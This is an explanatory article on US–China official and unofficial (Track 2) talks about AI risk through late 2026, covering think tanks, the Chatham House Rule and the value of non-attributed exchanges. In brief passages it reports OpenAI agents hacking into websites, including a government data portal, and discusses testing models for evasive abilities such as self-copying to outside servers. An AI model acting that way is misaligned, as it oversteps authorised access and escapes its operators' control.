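# Track 2 diplomacy on AI risk between the United States and China, and the role of think tanks

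## Official and unofficial US–China talks on AI

In Track 2 diplomacy, former officials and experts outside government from two countries meet without the power to commit their governments. In Track 1, or ordinary diplomacy, serving officials speak for their governments. Track 1.5 brings both groups together, but the serving officials attend in a personal capacity. Think tanks, which study public policy in order to inform or influence policymakers, organise many of these meetings and supply many of the participants. Some think tanks are private, while others belong to a university, a ministry or a ruling party. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 series on AI and national security since October 2019, four years before their governments agreed to discuss AI officially.

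The official talks on risk deal with dangers that could affect both countries, whichever of them leads in AI. One is misuse by non-state actors, meaning criminals or terrorists who use AI to break into infrastructure or help build a biological weapon. The American company Anthropic drew attention to the cyber risk in 2026 when it withheld its model Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, as TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Another is loss of control, where an AI system does things that its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The news agency AFP recalled that case in a preview of the November talks, *What to expect from US-China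 AI safety talks*, published by The Straits Times. A third is military escalation, where AI in weapons or command systems starts or speeds up a conflict that neither leadership chose. These dangers overlap. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom AFP quoted, asked what would happen if such an agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

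### From Woodside to Busan, 2023–2025

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from the technology agencies. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. Each government published its own readout, and the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rule. Both said they wanted to keep talking, but they held no second session while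 Biden was in office.

In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, the two presidents met in Lima on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, as Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The commitment covers only that decision, and the White House gave no means of checking it. It was the one concrete AI commitment of the Biden years, but it does not appear to have come out of the one official meeting on AI, because the delegations in Geneva had apparently not discussed nuclear decisions.

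Donald Trump's second administration was at first lukewarm about resuming the talks. According to Geopolitechs, the real negotiation in that period was over chip controls and access to computing power. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Under the terms given in WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026), Washington cut tariffs, while Beijing suspended export controls on rare earths, the metals that high-tech manufacturers need, and agreed to buy American farm goods. None of these terms concerned AI, but it was through the trade negotiators that AI came back onto the official agenda.

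### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Guo described the purpose differently from Bessent, as developing and governing AI for the benefit of the international community. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that these were hard for competitors to agree on.

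TAG24 also carried the expectations of Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the Chinese half of the series with Brookings. He thought the agenda might be broader than in 2024 and take in, for instance, the effect of AI on jobs for the young. He also suggested that the two sides deal with chip exports in separate meetings, for the sake of the atmosphere. The governments then put the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of those consultations, in the United States, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). (The ministry's "first" leaves out the Geneva meeting.)

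Xi was in Washington on a state visit that day. Trump posted in the morning that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Both governments nevertheless announced two agreements on AI at the end of the visit. One confirmed the official AI dialogue, for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The other was to establish an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to the Chinese government's list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

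The American and Chinese accounts match closely on substance but differ on terminology. The White House fact sheet described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on terms. When reporters asked, the Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording. It neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi had seemed to like the new name, as AFP noted in The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

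The use of "superintelligence" is partly branding, since Trump dislikes the word "artificial". But researchers have long used the term for a machine far more capable than any human, so a channel for superintelligence incidents would, read literally, cover much less than one for AI incidents. The American government put the term into an agreement with China before defining it. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*.

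There is a smaller discrepancy over timing: the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November".

On 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from that exchange in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

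Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, as Global Times (2026) relayed it, Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account contains nothing about military decisions. The next day Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on that subject. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he phrased it differently, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. All of this is in the Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should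 involve humans, Bessent says*.

A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target, while a rule about launching major operations would not, provided that a person had ordered the campaign. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how it would be monitored, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents said to each other, and Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with his account. But the Lima commitment rests on a written White House statement that the Chinese government echoed, while the Shenzhen commitment rests on an American official's television interview. It is safer to treat the Shenzhen commitment as an American description of a conversation than as an agreed text.

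Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times. The newspaper asked the White House for details but had received none by publication. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations". In May he had called guardrails hard to reconcile with competition, and in September he had wanted to leave AI where it was. His position has moved towards cooperation over the year, but only in remarks to the press, and he has not specified what the guardrails are.

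### Where the official talks stand in December 2026

The Chinese Commerce Ministry counts a September meeting as the first session of the official AI dialogue. This is consistent with both governments' promise of a "next" exchange. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the second session. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which suggests that the presidents' meeting did not count as the exchange. Both reports predate the 27th, so they show that the two sides planned a session but not whether the delegations met.

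Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, according to UDN. The two men created the dialogue, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. Both are also their governments' chief trade negotiators. Diplomats and national security staff ran the Geneva talks, so outside experts who hope to get an idea into the talks now have different officials to reach.

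The incident channel was still a plan in mid-November. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, public statements still did not show who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The governments also had not published a definition of an incident. In an interview with AFP, the investor Stephen Wu wondered whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

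The fullest public list of unresolved issues comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, which published it in October as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that time in September was very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian wanted them to start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then set rules for the channel, covering which events a government must report, how fast, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to. Yuyuan Tantian also called for bringing more countries into the discussion, though Washington has shown little enthusiasm for global rules.

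The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at the Trump family's Doral resort in Miami. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come and that the two would meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The Chinese government said in September that Xi intended to attend. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026). AI could fall under the last of these, but neither president has promised a new agreement on it. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the Americans had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the event chiefly as a setting for the two leaders.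 Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told AFP before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The official talks now have presidential backing and named leaders, but the two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, which military actions are "major", or how much a person must do to count as involved. Experts can work on these questions without official authority, and Yuyuan Tantian consulted core participants in US–China Track 2 talks for its commentary. But those participants cannot sign an agreement or staff a hotline, and the presidents and their trade teams made the deals of 2026.

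## What makes a meeting Track 2, and how one is run

Unofficial talks between adversaries are older than the name Track 2. In the 1960s John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned scholar, ran workshops on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. He left officials out because he thought they could only defend positions and bargain, according to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, an essay from the Ottawa policy centre CIPS. He wanted "influentials", people close to power who could think freely and take ideas back to decision-makers. Organisers of US–China meetings still look for such people.

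### The term and its definitions

The name "Track 2" comes from Joseph Montville, then a US Foreign Service officer. By his own account for Esalen, a retreat centre in California, he was attending a workshop there on relations with the Soviet Union when the organisers asked everyone why they had come. He replied that his own work could be called track one diplomacy and his hosts' private contacts with Soviet citizens track two.

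He and the psychiatrist William Davidson put the term into print in 1981, in an article called "Foreign Policy According to Freud". In *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville later quoted the article's definition of it as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that is open-minded, often altruistic and "based on best case analysis". The last phrase reflects the article's main argument, which the Context Institute reproduces in part. Diplomats have to assume the worst about an adversary to protect their country, and two governments that both do so can frighten each other into a conflict. Private citizens are free to start from the best case.

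That definition is broad enough to cover a student exchange, and in 1987 Montville narrowed it. He described Track 2 as a process for helping official leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and without bargaining, and said it was "in no way a substitute" for official relations. He also gave it a second task, educating public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace. The US–China expert dialogues concentrate on helping officials and do little to educate the public.

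Peter Jones, who runs unofficial dialogues from the University of Ottawa, doubts in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that one definition can cover every case. Some writers define Track 2 by what happens in the room, others by who takes part or by its place before a formal negotiation, but each approach leaves out real meetings. In an article for Canadian Government Executive, Jones instead lists what most of these dialogues have in common. They are small and often run by an impartial facilitator. Participants hold no office, but organisers expect them to influence thinking at home. They step back from official positions and look for alternatives together. They meet repeatedly and quietly, under a rule of non-attribution that lets them use what they heard without identifying the speaker. Jones would drop the word "diplomacy" because he thinks only people who represent a state practise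 it.

### Four tests

Four questions separate Track 2 from its neighbours.

| Kind of meeting | Who attends? | For whom do they speak? | Who sets the agenda? | Whom does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials | Their governments | The governments | The governments, if they agree |
| Track 1.5 | Experts and serving officials | Themselves, officials included | The organisers, often after consulting officials | Nobody |
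| Track 2 | Experts and former officials | Themselves | The organising institutions | Nobody |
| Back channel | Anyone a government trusts | The government that sent them | The governments | The governments, if they agree |
| Scientific conference | Researchers | Themselves | The scientific organisers | Nobody |
| Public forum | Anyone the host invites | Themselves or their employers | The host | Nobody |

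People usually tell the tracks apart by who attends. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took part in US–China talks that it classed as Track 1.5 because serving policymakers and military officers joined the experts. USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* notes that some scholars go by purpose instead, and call any direct talks aimed at a settlement Track 1, whoever conducts them.

Track 2 differs from a back channel mainly in whom the participants speak for. According to Jones, people in a back channel have instructions from their governments, while Track 2 participants have none and should never act as though they do. Secrecy doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since a Track 2 meeting can be secret too. Private American citizens also have a legal reason to be careful, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime to deal with a foreign government without authority in order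 to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Officials, too, worry about being misrepresented. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, recalled in his foreword to Jones's book that he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that the US government had no part in some Track 2 initiative.

In practice a single meeting can serve both purposes. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, described an example to NPR (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). After China suspended military talks in 2022, American officials used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas for resuming them, then negotiated through formal channels. A proposal that a delegate passes on at an official's request is a back-channel message, even if everyone else in the room is speaking only for themselves.

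Chinese and Western scientists also meet without official authority. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and two other computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement by the organiser FAR.AI, reports that scientists from China and the West proposed a joint strategy against AI risks. The meeting comes close to Track 2 because it aimed to influence policy, but its participants attended as scientists rather than as people with access to a ministry, and they appealed to the whole world. An ordinary research conference, where people present results to their peers, is even less like Track 2.

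A public forum can bring together much the same people as a Track 2 meeting. When Chinese and American scholars met at a think tank dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, Zhang (2026) named speakers and reported their views in China Daily. Scholars who expect a state newspaper to report what they say have little reason to try out a concession.

### Organising a meeting

An American organiser first needs a Chinese counterpart, partly because delegates and agendas on the Chinese side usually require official approval. Some counterparts are very close to power. The Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of American foreign policy figures, started its series in 2013 with the Communist Party's Central Party School. The series had Xi's explicit endorsement, according to the group's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. Other organisers choose a counterpart by subject. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations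 holds its security dialogue with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, while universities have hosted its economic dialogue.

The costs are modest, mostly flights and meeting expenses, and foundations and some governments have traditionally paid them. Jones thinks a facilitator should refuse money that comes with conditions and be open about who is paying. Supporters sometimes take part in the meetings themselves. The Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, organised a Beijing dialogue on nuclear stability and AI. The Hong Kong foundation CUSEF supported the event, and its president moderated several panels. A moderator helps decide which points the group pursues, without dictating its conclusions.

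Choosing delegates raises what Jones calls the autonomy dilemma. Retired senior officials can get a hearing for an idea, but they tend to think like the people who replaced them. Independent thinkers may have new ideas that no official wants to hear. The pool of well-connected people is also small, so the same ones keep turning up. Jones offers no solution beyond staying aware of the problem and steering the talk away from an exchange of official positions.

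The two institutions then settle the agenda. It helps to take up a subject early. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, credits the talks with exploring questions before the governments had fully formed their positions. Scott Kennedy, who runs Track 2 talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that such talks need some official support on both sides to work. Some participants said the Trump administration was less engaged than its predecessors.

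Many dialogue series meet in the United States or China. The National Committee's economic dialogue met in New York in January 2023 and in Shanghai in April 2026. Meeting in a third country means neither side has to host, and can make it easier to include a mediator or other governments. Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies holds a yearly exchange with American and Chinese participants. The 2026 meeting had more than 40 participants, including senior defence officials, according to MINDEF's *RSIS 7th Trilateral Exchange 2026 Examines the Next Phase of US-China Relations* (2026). Because serving officials took part, the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

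In Burton's method, the facilitator proposes no solution but gets the participants to treat the dispute as a shared problem and analyse it before they look for answers. US–China series often have a leader for each delegation instead of a facilitator, as the economic dialogue in Shanghai did. That round lasted two days, according to SAIF's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026).

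Organisers also have to decide what, if anything, to publish. A joint text gives officials something they can use, but delegates have to agree on every line and defend it at home. Organisers can record disagreement more easily in a report of their own. After a Track 2 meeting in May 2026, Thornton and Sparkman (2026) wrote under their own names in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* that participants differed over the causes of current tensions. Some organisers publish nothing. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at New America, a Washington think tank, attended several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't feel they need to reach a public consensus.

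Participants in a round of talks may debrief their own governments, and visiting delegates often call on the host's officials. ECNS's *China-U.S. Track 2 economic dialogue adds to increasing efforts to stabilize relations* (2023) reported that Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, received the American delegation to the economic dialogue in October 2023. Seven months later, the same department led the Chinese team at the Geneva meeting on AI. The delegates therefore had access to the relevant department, but the visit doesn't show that they discussed AI with its officials.

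The organisers then start on the next round. The economic dialogue reached its 30th round in Shanghai, after 16 years. Beran, by then the incoming president of the National Committee, told NPR before the September 2026 summit that its next meeting was a couple of months away. Her team was working out how to use whatever the two presidents said about AI to open discussion of the subject.

### The digital economy dialogue of October 2025

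The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The National Committee published the results in *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), a nine-page document subtitled "Consensus Agreement". The talks were off the record, but the document names all 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates.

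Xu Lin, the chairman of the Green Fund, led the Chinese delegation. It included professors, people from the semiconductor and electronics trade associations, and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the series with Brookings. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans, though the list gives only his university post. The other Americans were investors, a consultant, a Stanford researcher, an insurance executive, a technology lobbyist and the National Committee's president. Neither side brought anyone from a leading AI developer.

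The delegates discussed semiconductors, AI, 5G and 6G networks, and ways to get the two governments talking more. They found that the two countries use the word "safety" differently when discussing AI. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, while Americans who speak of AI security usually mean cyber operations, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The delegates thought uniform safety standards were unrealistic in the near term, so they proposed making the two countries' testing methods interoperable so that each could interpret the other's results.

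Their recommendations on AI include:

- official bilateral talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on such testing methods;
- a norm against cyber-attacks on each other's AI data centres and critical infrastructure;
- joint support for AI "red lines", or limits that nobody should cross, at the United Nations and elsewhere;
- a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, shielded from bilateral pressures;
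- joint research in less sensitive areas such as healthcare, and talks on data for training models.

The AI section doesn't cover military uses such as nuclear command or autonomous weapons, perhaps because the National Committee covers security in a separate dialogue, which it had held in Guizhou the week before. The delegates did not propose an emergency line for AI incidents or explain how either country would check that the other was following the norm on cyber-attacks. Elsewhere they asked for easier visas for Chinese scholars and for permits for chips and rare earths with civilian uses, so the AI proposals appeared alongside more contentious trade requests.

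This dialogue met the four tests for Track 2. The delegates were former officials, academics and industry figures, two non-governmental organisers convened them, and the "agreement" was a set of recommendations to their governments. The document is dated October 2025 but mentions a TikTok deal that came after the dialogue, so drafting continued after the meeting. The delegates wanted Track 2 formally linked to official talks in 2026, arguing that it was often the only working venue for discussing these issues in substance.

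### Cases at the edge

The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, hosted by the New York-based Asia Society and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which manages the party's foreign relations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40 people attended, including staff of Chinese government departments. The Americans it mentions came from strategic and business circles. World Journal's *中美1.5軌對話 中喊：恪守不衝突、不對抗底線* (2026) reports that Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's president and a former Australian prime minister, also attended. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) mentions government officials from both countries, but none of the three articles names a serving American official.

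Liu Haixing, the head of the International Department, gave the keynote. According to Global Times, he told both countries to reject zero-sum games and avoid confrontation. He co-hosted the meeting and opened it with his leadership's policy, so he was hardly there in a personal capacity. The day before, the Americans had met a vice foreign minister and Wang Huning, a member of the party's top ruling body. The Chinese side of the dialogue was close to Track 1, while the American side, judging by the people named, was closer to Track 2.

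The readouts also differ on who brought up AI. Xinhua's English report attributes the call for cooperation on AI to "representatives" in general. The party's press release, as relayed by Lianhe Zaobao's *中美举行1.5轨对话 围绕新时代中美务实合作交流* (2026), attributes it to Asia Society co-chair John Thornton and other Americans. Liu's list of areas for cooperation ranges from trade to law enforcement but omits AI. Both versions come from the Chinese side, so they are weak evidence of what the Americans said.

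Organisers want participants like a retired vice minister whose old ministry still listens to her. Many of the 70 or so participants in Jones's South Asian dialogues once held power and still have their successors' attention, according to the University of Ottawa. She can tell the ministry what she heard and remain a Track 2 participant, but if the ministry gives her a message to deliver, she becomes a back channel while she is delivering it. The Americans may be unable to tell which she is doing, and she may have reasons not to tell them.

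In the third case, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the talks, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises its report. A participant said that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Briefing a government is different from taking its instructions, so on this account the talks were Track 2 rather than a back channel.

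The talks were still unusual, because company staff can influence what their employers build. An understanding on safety research could take effect inside a company without any government acting on it, but only on the American side. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the talks, which were led by the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation.

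### Which AI topics suit Track 2

Company staff also know things that could help a rival. Guest and Williams (2024) identify which topics carry that risk in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They worry about two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, where a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how good that country's systems are. The rival might then attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess what those systems can do.

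Most governance questions are fairly safe to discuss because participants can rely on public information. Guest and Williams recommend comparing national regulations, company safety practices, possible red lines and designs for international institutions. Participants can also discuss how AI might cause a catastrophe, as long as they stick to published research. Even then, a stray remark can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a delegate mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular danger, listeners may infer that the models are close to posing it.

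Technical safety is harder, since many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model easier to steer, including for a rival's purposes. Guest and Williams prefer methods that do little to make a model more useful, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally, stopping it from seeking excessive influence, or keeping several systems safe when they interact. They advise against sharing details of how developers protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because those details could help someone steal them.

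Guest and Williams distinguish tests for offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, from tests for evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a server that its developer does not control. Testers often prompt or retrain a model to bring out the ability they are looking for, so explaining how to test for an offensive ability can teach a rival how to obtain it. Guest and Williams consider evasive tests the better topic because a rival has less obvious use for a model that escapes its own operators. They concede that the methods used in evasive tests might also help someone build more capable agents.

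The brief does not cover spying on delegates who travel to meetings, or weigh the danger of a leak against the accidents that franker talk might prevent. Its distinction between offensive and evasive abilities has also become harder to maintain, because an agent that can hack into outside websites, as OpenAI's have, can use that skill both to attack and to escape. Bessent's proposal in November 2026 that the two governments compare how they test advanced models before release has the same problem, because the most informative comparisons would also reveal the most.

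## Non-attribution and deniability

Organisers can limit leaks by choosing topics carefully. They also set rules for what delegates may repeat afterwards, and the best known comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London.

### The Chatham House Rule and its neighbours

Under the Chatham House Rule, participants in a meeting "are free to use the information received", but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant. A delegate to a meeting held under the Rule in Beijing may publish a proposal she heard there, but may not write that it came from a Tsinghua professor. Organisers can apply the Rule to a whole meeting or to one session.

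Under the Chatham House Rule, a participant may say that she heard information at a meeting. A stricter version, printed by Chatham House (2001), barred participants from mentioning that their information came from a meeting of the institute. According to the same page, Chatham House can discipline its own members for breaking the Rule, but many other organisations that use it have no sanctions and rely on people treating it as "morally binding".

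The Rule also covers attendance. Organisers may name speakers to advertise an event but should not circulate the list of participants outside the meeting, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a handout for an industry conference. *On the Chatham House Rule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that attendance should be secret only when a group asks for it. Some organisers of US–China talks already publish their delegates' names, so they are using something looser than the Rule.

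Journalists and officials have their own terms, which people at meetings often borrow.

| Ground rule | May a participant repeat the content in public? | How may they describe the speaker? | May they say who attended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | By name and title | Yes |
| Not for attribution | Yes | By a general label, such as "a White House aide" | The rule doesn't cover this |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | Not by name or affiliation | No |
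| Off the record | No | Not at all | The rule doesn't cover this |
| Closed list of participants | The rule doesn't cover this | The rule doesn't cover this | No |

"Not for attribution" gives a speaker less cover than the Chatham House Rule. Time magazine equates it with "on background", which lets a reporter quote the words and describe the speaker without identifying him or her directly. Under the State Department's ground rules for interviews, the official chooses to be labeled a "State Department official" or an "Administration official". Either label reveals the speaker's affiliation, which the Chatham House Rule forbids.

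The term "off the record" causes the most confusion. Under the State Department's definition, reporters may use nothing they hear. But people often say "off the record" when they mean "on background", according to a journalism guide from Oxford University Press, and reporters sometimes use what they hear as a lead to other sources. The National Committee must have meant something looser when it called its digital economy talks off the record, since it published the delegates' names and recommendations and kept secret only who said what.

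### Speaker, government and exchange

Non-attribution protects the speaker. An American who concedes a point to Beijing, or a Chinese scholar who expresses doubt about her government's policy, could face consequences if a newspaper printed the remark under their name.

Deniability protects a government by letting it disown an idea that no one with authority proposed. It doesn't depend on hiding anyone's name. R. David Edelman, a former American official, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua publicly discussed the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings. Neither holds government office, so neither government had to stand behind what they said. By contrast, an "administration official" who briefs reporters on background is anonymous but may be giving the government's position.

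Talks need protection from the press while they are under way, because coverage can push delegates back into positions they have to defend. Before American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024 to discuss military AI, two of the Americans spoke to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who wanted to remain anonymous. They asked the outlet to hold the story until the talks were over, to "protect the process".

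None of this stops governments from debriefing delegates. The Chatham House Rule contains no exception for governments, so a delegate who names a speaker to her ministry breaks it. Unlike a newspaper story, though, a debrief is private, and the organisers will probably never hear about it. A speaker's own compatriots are also in the room, and many Chinese scholars have to report on their foreign contacts.

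The Americans who went to Thailand were open about their own debriefs. DefenseScoop reported that the team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and was due to discuss the results with them afterwards. The anonymous former official said people like him could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and he hoped the Chinese did the same. He was sure every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, since a report sent through Chinese intelligence would get his points to Beijing faster.

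Chinese scholars also describe this function openly. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told Global Times in August 2026 that Track 1.5 talks convey assessments and proposals to "decision-making departments". The US government sometimes pays for the analysis. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the research in Santoro and Gromoll's *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, which the US government may reprint for its own use.

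A delegate can be anonymous to the public in both countries but still known by name to his own country's security service. The press may be the greater worry for an American with a pension and a university post, but probably not for a Chinese scholar.

### The argument for non-attribution

The usual case for these rules depends on three claims: people say more when nobody will quote them, the other side learns from what they add, and governments can adopt the useful parts without losing face. If any of these claims is false, a meeting is unlikely to help policy.

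Most of the evidence that people say more when their remarks are not attributed comes from those who run or attend such meetings. Samm Sacks, who attended AI dialogues in the summer of 2026, called them "very substantive" in an NPR interview carried by KPBS. Her point about not needing a public consensus describes a benefit beyond anonymity. When a meeting has to end in a joint statement, delegates start bargaining over wording because any remark might end up in the draft. Without that requirement, they can raise an idea and later drop it.

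An American promise not to quote a Chinese delegate gives her little extra freedom if she mainly fears her own superiors and they will get a report anyway. The May 2026 meeting that Thornton and Sparkman summarised gives some support to this concern. They attached no names to opinions, yet the Chinese views they recorded were close to Beijing's public ones. Chinese participants wanted "respect for China's core interests" and objected strongly to American arms sales to Taiwan.

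Partial protection can still be useful, because a superior may tolerate, or even want, a remark in a closed room that he would have to punish in print. The anonymous American told DefenseScoop about an exchange on acceptable error rates for weapons that would be unlikely on the record. A Chinese participant, whom he called an official, said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, and the man replied by asking whether that would mean one dead American.

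But the American added that the man may have been joking, in which case the Americans learned nothing about Chinese standards from his remark. This weakens the claim that frank remarks are informative. Economists call the general problem "cheap talk". A speaker who loses nothing by making a statement can make it whether or not it is true, so listeners have little reason to believe it.

At talks on nuclear weapons in March 2024, the Americans were worried that China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. David Santoro, the American organiser, later described the exchange without naming the Chinese delegates, who he said had replied that they were "absolutely convinced" China could win without nuclear weapons (quoted in The Japan Times, 2024).

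How much should that move a listener? By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true, after someone asserts it, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio: the chance that he would say it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would say it if it were false. Suppose a listener starts at 50 per cent on whether China has ruled out nuclear use over Taiwan. Suppose also that the delegates would offer reassurance 95 per cent of the time if it had, and 90 per cent of the time if it had not, since reassurance suits Beijing either way. The listener should then move only to about 51 per cent. If the delegates would give false reassurance just 30 per cent of the time, the same words should move her to 76 per cent. (The figures are invented, but the gap between the two results is the whole objection.)

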